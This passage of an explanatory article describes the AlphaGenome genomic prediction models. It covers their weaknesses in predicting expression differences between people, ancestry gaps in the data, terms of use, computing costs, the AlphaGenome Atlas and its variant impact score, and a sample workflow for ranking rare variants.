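Early conditioning would not correct such an error, because it gives the network information about the cell type, not about how one promoter drives a whole transcript. Distillation is unlikely to help much either. The student trains on mutated DNA, but its target values come from teachers that trained on intact promoters. AlphaGenome 2's new single-cell output might help, since it gives one value for the whole gene instead of one for each DNA letter. But the network could still base that value mostly on the exons. Researchers could test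 this by disrupting promoters in the model's input and comparing both kinds of output with laboratory measurements.

Training on experiments that disrupt DNA would address the cause more directly. Nagai and colleagues argue for a cycle in which researchers find where a model fails, run experiments on those cases and update the model with the results.

### Differences between people

The best-known weakness of sequence models is that they poorly predict how gene expression differs between people. In 2023, two groups tested Enformer and similar models on the DNA of people whose gene expression had been measured in the lab. The models predicted well which genes have high or low expression. For most genes, however, they predicted poorly which people express the gene more, and for many genes they tended to predict higher expression in people who had lower expression.

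An error on a single variant can make a model predict the differences between people in the wrong direction. Suppose one variant causes most of the differences in a gene's expression, and each copy of a G raises expression by 2 units. If the model predicts a drop of 1 unit per copy, it will rank people with two copies lowest when they should be highest. The correlation between predicted and measured expression across people will be strongly negative, even if the model predicts the gene's average expression perfectly.

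A model can also get the main variant right and still fail, because small errors accumulate over many variants. Suppose that a gene has one variant with a true effect of 0.3 and 1,000 others nearby with no effect, but that the model gives each of the others a false effect of 0.01 in a random direction. If all the variants are equally common and people inherit them independently, the false effects together have a typical size of:

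0.01 × √1,000 ≈ 0.32

This is slightly more than the real effect. The correlation between predicted and true genetic differences would be about 0.69. If the model also underestimated the real effect, predicting 0.1, the correlation would drop to 0.30. Age, diet and illness also affect expression, so DNA explains only part of the variation between people. If it explained a fifth, the same model's correlation with measured expression would be about 0.13, and even a perfect model would reach no more than 0.45.

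A model can be useful for scoring single variants but poor at predicting a person's gene expression. Geneticists usually test single-variant predictions on a selected list of variants with clear effects. To predict expression from a whole genome, the model must also predict almost no effect for the hundreds or thousands of harmless variants around each gene.

This remained a problem in 2025 and 2026. When it launched AlphaGenome 1, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had not designed or validated the model for predictions from personal genomes, which it called a known challenge. Murphy and colleagues list the combined effects of the variants in a personal genome among the gaps that AlphaGenome 1 left. In early 2026, Nagai and colleagues still wrote that sequence models generalise inconsistently across genetic variation.

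Training on many people's DNA has helped mainly with genes that were in the training data. Bjerregaard and colleagues tested this with a simple linear model, not AlphaGenome, using the DNA of 729 people and the expression of 557 genes on chromosome 22. As a control, they refitted the model after swapping genomes between people from the same population. For new people but familiar genes, using the right person's DNA raised the correlation by 0.036 with a 1,000-letter window and by 0.062 with an 8,000-letter window. For genes in regions outside the training data, the gain with the 8,000-letter window was practically zero. The model had learned which letters go with high expression at particular places in the genome, much as an eQTL study does, but no rule that applied elsewhere. Nagai and colleagues report a similar pattern in large networks that other researchers fine-tuned on personal genomes.

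DNA language models have a related difficulty. Bjerregaard and colleagues chose 512 places on chromosome 22 where people differ and had the models predict which letter a person carries there from that person's surrounding DNA. All the language models they compared did worse than giving each of the four letters a probability of 25%, which produces an error of 2 bits per letter. The test gave equal weight to carriers of the reference letter and carriers of the alternative, so a model that was confident in the same letter for everyone would have a high average error. For example, a model that always gave the reference letter a 90% probability and split the rest evenly among the other three would have an error of 0.15 bits for carriers of the reference letter and 4.9 bits for carriers of the alternative, an average of about 2.5.

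Combinations of variants are harder to predict because one variant can change the effect of another. AlphaGenome 1 predicts some of these interactions, with a correlation of 0.260 for differences between DNA backgrounds. But when the researchers averaged its two predictions for each mutation, its overall correlation with the measured effects fell only from 0.528 to 0.521. A model can therefore do well on overall effects while predicting interactions poorly.

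One cause of the problem remains in AlphaGenome 2, which was still trained on the human and mouse reference genomes rather than the donors' own DNA. Its higher recall of causal eQTLs should help, since those variants produce many of the differences between people. But recall at 90% precision depends on the highest-scoring variants, while a prediction for a whole person also depends on the many small errors below the cut-off. Researchers could test this directly by running the model on both chromosome copies of each TenK10K donor and calculating, for each gene, the correlation between predicted and measured expression across donors.

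### Whose DNA the data come from

Newzroom dot Africa notes that tools built mainly on European data can miss variants that matter to people of African ancestry. This is probably less of a problem in training AlphaGenome 2 than in testing and using it.

The patterns that the network learns from the reference genome, such as the DNA letters that a transcription factor binds, should be nearly the same in everyone, because these proteins hardly differ between populations. The donors' ancestry still has some influence, because the network trains on the reference sequence even where a donor's DNA differs from it. According to Newzroom dot Africa, Google DeepMind doesn't state how many of the genomes or cell profiles come from people of African ancestry, so outsiders can't estimate the size of this effect.

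The 1,925 donors in TenK10K's first phase were all of European ancestry, so the recall of 30% applies to variants that are common in Europeans. If a letter makes up 20% of copies in a West African population but 0.1% in Europeans, the TenK10K donors would have about four copies of it among them, while the same number of West African donors would have about 770. AlphaGenome 2 can score the variant either way, but only the West African cohort could show whether the score is right. Recall may well be similar for other variants, but the TenK10K test can't confirm that.

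In practice, the main weakness is the GWAS that supplies the candidate variants. The leading variant in a European GWAS is often just a neighbour of the causal one. If the two don't usually occur together in another population, the leading variant is a poor predictor of disease risk there. The causal variant should still be informative, because it has the same direct effect on the DNA wherever it occurs. A model that correctly identifies the causal variant could therefore make European results more useful for other populations, but only if that variant is present in the European data.

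AlphaGenome 2's design changes do not affect who takes part in GWAS or eQTL studies, but researchers could use existing data to check its accuracy across populations. Bjerregaard and colleagues' personal-DNA test used people from a globally diverse cohort with measured gene expression, so a test using their data could report recall separately for variants common in Africa, Asia or Europe.

### Experts' cautions and Google DeepMind's stated limitations

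Outside scientists disagree about how useful these models are. Steven Salzberg, a computational biologist at Johns Hopkins University, said of programs like AlphaGenome 1, "I see no value in them at all right now" (The New York Times, 2026). Mark Gerstein told the newspaper that he would probably add AlphaGenome to his tools for exploring DNA. In Live Science's *Google DeepMind's latest AI tool promises a new era for genetics research*, Greg Findlay of the Francis Crick Institute called the AlphaGenome Atlas, which contains AlphaGenome 1's predictions, "a great resource." According to the same article, the predictions aren't always accurate.

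Salzberg's view is hard to reconcile with BEND 2.0. In one task, the models searched nearly 600 candidate mutations per element for one that reproduces a known variant's effect. AlphaGenome 1's ten top-ranked choices included a match in 62% of cases, compared with 38% for ten random choices. Testing the model's choices would save a laboratory some experiments, but in more than a third of cases all ten would fail.

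Google DeepMind has acknowledged several of the weaknesses that outsiders found. When it launched AlphaGenome 1, it said that regulatory elements more than 100,000 letters from their gene were still a challenge, and that it wanted to improve predictions specific to cells and tissues. AlphaGenome 2 reportedly improved on both. The company also said that predicting molecular effects doesn't fully explain how variants lead to disease, which is also true of the new model. According to AlphaGenome 2's documentation, the company hasn't benchmarked the model on large structural variants or synthetic DNA.

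Both models are for research only, and Gayoso and colleagues have not validated AlphaGenome 2 for clinical use or diagnosis. One danger in a clinic would be to read a low score as proof that a variant is harmless. Suppose that a variant has a 50% chance of affecting a gene, and that the model flags 30% of causal variants and 3.3% of the others. If it doesn't flag this one, the chance that the variant affects the gene is still:

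0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.967) ≈ 0.42

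## Access, computing cost and precomputed predictions

Researchers at universities and other non-commercial organisations can use AlphaGenome 2 for free through the AlphaGenome API, an online service that runs the model on Google's computers. They install version 2.0.0 of the software, which sends the DNA sequence and the condition to Google and returns the predictions. For commercial research, Google DeepMind offers only a private preview. It plans to release the code and the weights (the numbers the network learned in training) after the paper's formal publication, according to PyTorchKR's *AlphaGenome 2 출시* (2026), a Korean forum's summary of the launch.

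### Terms of use

The API's outputs are for non-commercial research only. Google DeepMind also forbids users to train machine learning models on them or use them for clinical decisions. The same rules apply to the scores in AlphaGenome Atlas, the company's database of precomputed predictions.

The training rule bars a laboratory from running AlphaGenome 2 on a million sequences and then training a small, fast network to copy the results. On a plain reading, the rule also bars training a classifier that takes AlphaGenome's scores as inputs, though Google DeepMind built the Atlas's own impact score that way. Under the clinical rule, a hospital can't base a diagnosis on a prediction. A researcher can use the prediction to choose an experiment, and the result can then count as evidence.

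AlphaGenome 1 is easier to study and modify because researchers can download its weights. Google DeepMind grants access as soon as a researcher accepts the terms. It has also released the training data, except the data from GTEx tissues, whose licence doesn't allow it. The code has an open licence, but the weights are for non-commercial use only. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025) excludes companies even when their research is non-commercial, with an exception for journalism. Researchers may fine-tune the model or train a new one on its outputs if the result stays under the same terms. Google can end a user's rights at any time, and the user must then delete every copy.

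Researchers generally need a model's weights to use numbers from inside the network, as two studies did with AlphaGenome 1. MUSS is built on AlphaGenome 1's encoder, and Bjerregaard and colleagues fitted new formulas to the model's internal description of the DNA. Some hospitals may also refuse to send patients' RNA data to an outside company, and they would have to wait until they can run AlphaGenome 2 themselves.

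AlphaGenome 1 was available only through the API for its first seven months. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that by the time the weights came out in January 2026, more than 3,000 scientists were using the API and it was processing about a million requests a day. On the same schedule, AlphaGenome 2's weights would come out around June 2027, but the date depends on when a journal publishes the paper.

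### The cost of one condition at a time

AlphaGenome 2 reruns the whole network for each condition, so predictions for 100 cell types take 100 passes, compared with one for AlphaGenome 1. Submitting the conditions as a list saves the researcher some programming but doesn't reduce the number of passes.

The free service can easily handle a small study. Scoring 20 variants in 30 cell types, for example, takes 600 variant scores. Google DeepMind's *Exploring the genome with AlphaGenome*, written before AlphaGenome 2 came out, describes the API as suitable for thousands of predictions but probably not for more than a million. A researcher with 3,000 variants would need 3,000 scoring requests to cover every tissue with AlphaGenome 1, but 1.2 million to cover 400 conditions with AlphaGenome 2.

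The difference is decisive for the whole genome. The figures in the table are based on AlphaGenome 1's time per variant, rounded up to one second on one H100 chip, and on the assumption that AlphaGenome 2 takes equally long for each condition.

| Task | Variant scores | Time on one chip | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGenome 1, all 9 billion single-letter changes | 9 billion | 285 years | 104 days |
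| AlphaGenome 2, the same changes in 100 conditions | 900 billion | 28,500 years | 29 years |
| AlphaGenome 2, 7 million variants in 300 conditions | 2.1 billion | 67 years | 24 days |

A complete atlas for 100 cell types would therefore be impractical even for a company with Google's resources, while scoring the 7 million variants that Gayoso and colleagues chose was easily feasible. One compromise would be to score only the changes inside each cell type's active enhancers. A cell type's active enhancers cover about 0.89% of the genome, so 100 cell types would take about 8 billion scores, slightly fewer than in the first row. But this atlas would miss variants that create a new enhancer in inactive DNA and most variants that affect splicing.

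### AlphaGenome Atlas

Google DeepMind released AlphaGenome Atlas, its collection of AlphaGenome 1 predictions, in September 2026, two months before AlphaGenome 2. It covers about 9 billion single-letter changes because each of the genome's three billion letters can change to any of three other letters. Kahn (2026), in *Google DeepMind publishes AI-powered predictions for the effect of all 9 billion*, reports that each change has about 27,000 predictions on average, and that the team also scored more than 100 million insertions and deletions found in people.

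The database is a petabyte, or a million gigabytes, which Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome Atlas team says is more than 30 times the size of the AlphaFold Database of protein structures. Few researchers need all of it. They can look up single variants on a website without writing code, or download summary files. The file of impact scores is 88.5 gigabytes (Switzerland Omics, 2026), small enough to fit on an ordinary laptop. Jonathan Sebat, a geneticist at the University of California, San Diego, expects the Atlas to simplify his laboratory's work because his team can look up results instead of computing them (Scientific American's *New Google DeepMind atlas could transform our understanding of genetic diseases*).

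Companies will need a licence. Google DeepMind promised commercial access to the Atlas through Google Cloud, where it already offers AlphaGenome 1. Constantin (2026), in *Google's map of every possible DNA typo could speed up rare disease*, found no published price at launch.

### How the impact score is made

Nobody can rank variants by 27,000 numbers at once, so the Atlas also gives each variant a single AlphaGenome Variant Impact (AVI) score. A separate, much smaller model computes it from 18 inputs, which Switzerland Omics describes:

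| Inputs | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted effects on accessibility, factor binding, histone marks, RNA production and processing, and DNA contacts | 10 | AlphaGenome 1 |
| Predicted harm from changing one building block of a protein | 1 | AlphaMissense, an earlier Google DeepMind model |
| Whether the variant cuts a protein short or shifts its code, removes its start signal, or removes its stop signal | 3 | Variant Effect Predictor, a standard annotation program |
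| How well evolution has preserved the letter | 2 | Comparisons of many species' genomes |
| Whether the variant is an insertion or a deletion | 2 | The variant itself |

Reducing AlphaGenome 1's thousands of predictions to ten numbers discards most of the information about where a variant acts, so a high AVI score doesn't show which cell type the variant affects.

For a single-letter change, the model calculates:

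raw score = (*w* + *w*<sub>v</sub>) · *x* + *b* + *b*<sub>v</sub>

Here *x* contains the 16 biological inputs but not the two for insertions and deletions. The weights *w* and the constant *b* are the same for every variant. A small neural network computes *w*<sub>v</sub> and *b*<sub>v</sub> for each variant, so an input can count for more in some combinations than in others. Suppose a variant has a splicing input of 0.8 and an accessibility input of 0.5, and both fixed weights are 1. If the network adds 2 to the weight for splicing and 0.2 to the weight for accessibility, splicing contributes 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 and accessibility contributes 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. The released score averages six such models, and the Atlas also shows how much each input contributed.

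Google DeepMind trained the score on gnomAD, a public database of how common variants are in different populations, rather than on diagnoses. Natural selection tends to keep harmful variants rare, so the developers labelled a variant "impactful" if its estimated frequency was below 0.1% in every ancestry group, and "neutral" otherwise. Some letter changes arise by mutation more often than others, so they balanced the two groups by the type of change and the letters on either side. The labels are crude, since many rare variants are harmless and rare only because they arose recently. But the model can still learn that damaging splicing changes matter, for example, if they make up a larger share of the impactful group than of the neutral one.

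This training makes the score better suited to rare diseases than to common ones. Most variants that a GWAS finds are common, so by this rule they belong to the neutral group, even if they slightly raise disease risk. The score may also underrate variants that cause illness only in old age, when natural selection has little effect.

The last step turns the raw score into a rank:

AVI = −10 × log₁₀(share of single-letter changes that score at least as high)

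The top 10% of possible changes have an AVI score of at least 10, the top 1% at least 20, and the top 0.1% at least 30. About 90 million possible changes score 20 or more, and a score of 20 doesn't mean a 99% chance of causing disease.

### Results from the Atlas

The best-known result is a *DNM1* variant that researchers found in a patient with severe epilepsy. Kahn reports that splicing accounted for 69% of its AVI score. The predicted splice site is in a version of the gene found only in the brain and would add 13 amino acids to the protein. Earlier RNA tests were inconclusive because they used blood cells, which make very little of this part of the RNA. After laboratory confirmation, the researchers reclassified the variant as likely to cause disease.

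The laboratory work covered 796 variants in the same part of *DNM1*. AlphaGenome's splicing score reached 0.943 at identifying those that changed splicing, where 1 is perfect, and the older SpliceAI reached 0.940. The Atlas's advantage in this case therefore probably came from ranking different kinds of variant on one scale rather than from better splicing predictions. In a test on already solved rare-disease cases, the AVI score placed the known cause among a patient's top 50 candidates 29.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for CADD, a widely used older score.

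Gareth Hawkes of the University of Exeter used the Atlas to look for rare variants that affect the blood levels of any of 2,028 proteins. He analyzed whole genomes from about 54,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. He tested the variants in groups, keeping only the 1% with the strongest predicted effects. This produced 22% more associations with non-coding DNA than the same analysis without the Atlas.

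One of these groups lay near the gene *PLA2G7*. With all 526 rare variants included, the *p*-value was 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, which did not meet the study's threshold. The AVI filter left four variants and lowered the *p*-value to 1.7 × 10⁻¹³. An older filter, JARVIS, left 33 variants and gave a *p*-value of 3.6 × 10⁻¹¹, about half of AVI's improvement on a logarithmic scale.

Switzerland Omics points out that such an association doesn't confirm the predicted mechanism of any single variant. The AVI score also uses information about evolution and protein damage, so not all of its successes are evidence for AlphaGenome 1. Experiments that measure the effect of each change are stronger evidence, and the AVI score correlated best with the results in eight of ten such screens. Avsec told Kahn that AlphaGenome works well for variants that are in promoters or affect splicing, but can miss others, particularly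 those in enhancers.

### From a list of variants to particular cells

Google DeepMind recommends AlphaGenome 2 for new analyses and AlphaGenome 1 for a few specific purposes. Together with the Atlas, this gives researchers several places to start:

| Question | Suitable resource |
|---|---|
| Which of thousands of rare variants should I examine first? | AVI scores in the Atlas |
| In which tissues might this variant act? | AlphaGenome 1, or its predictions in the Atlas |
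| How does its effect compare with those of common variants? | AlphaGenome 1, which ranks scores against them |
| What does it do in a particular cell type? | AlphaGenome 2 with a reference condition |
| What does it do in cells that I have profiled? | AlphaGenome 2 with the cells' RNA data |
| Can I reproduce the results in the 2026 *Nature* paper? | AlphaGenome 1 |

Suppose a university researcher is studying a child with an unexplained immune disorder. Sequencing has found no damaging change in the child's proteins, but it has found 3,000 rare non-coding variants near genes involved in immunity. The researcher doesn't know which cells are affected, and Avsec recommends starting with the AVI score in that situation. The researcher can look up all 3,000 variants in the downloaded file without running any new predictions. If these variants were typical of all possible changes, about 30 would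 score 20 or more.

The researcher then checks what drives each high score. Suppose splicing accounts for most of the score in 12 variants, and chromatin or expression in the other 18. In the Atlas's tissue predictions, ten of the 18 have their strongest effects in blood or spleen. These predictions come mostly from bulk samples, so a variant that acts only in a rare immune cell could look weak at this stage.

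Next, the researcher runs AlphaGenome 2 on the ten variants in 30 immune conditions, which requires 300 variant scores. The original list would have required 90,000. One variant has an expression score of −0.9 in regulatory T cells, which restrain immune reactions, and about −0.1 in other T cells. These scores correspond to a predicted drop in expression of 46% in regulatory T cells and about 7% in other T cells.

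AlphaGenome 2 gives only the raw score, which doesn't show whether −0.9 is unusual. To find out, the researcher can score 200 common variants at similar distances from the gene in the same condition. If only two have effects as large, the child's variant is in roughly the top 1%. The researcher can also supply RNA data from the child's own T cells to see whether the predicted effect changes with the cells' current state. The next step is to edit that DNA letter in T cells and measure the gene's expression, since the terms of use don't allow a diagnosis based on the prediction.

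If the experiment finds nothing, the researcher should return to the variants the first filter removed. In the test on solved cases, a researcher who examined only the top 50 candidates would have missed the known cause about 70% of the time. For common variants from a GWAS, it makes more sense to skip the AVI score and start with AlphaGenome 2's precomputed scores.
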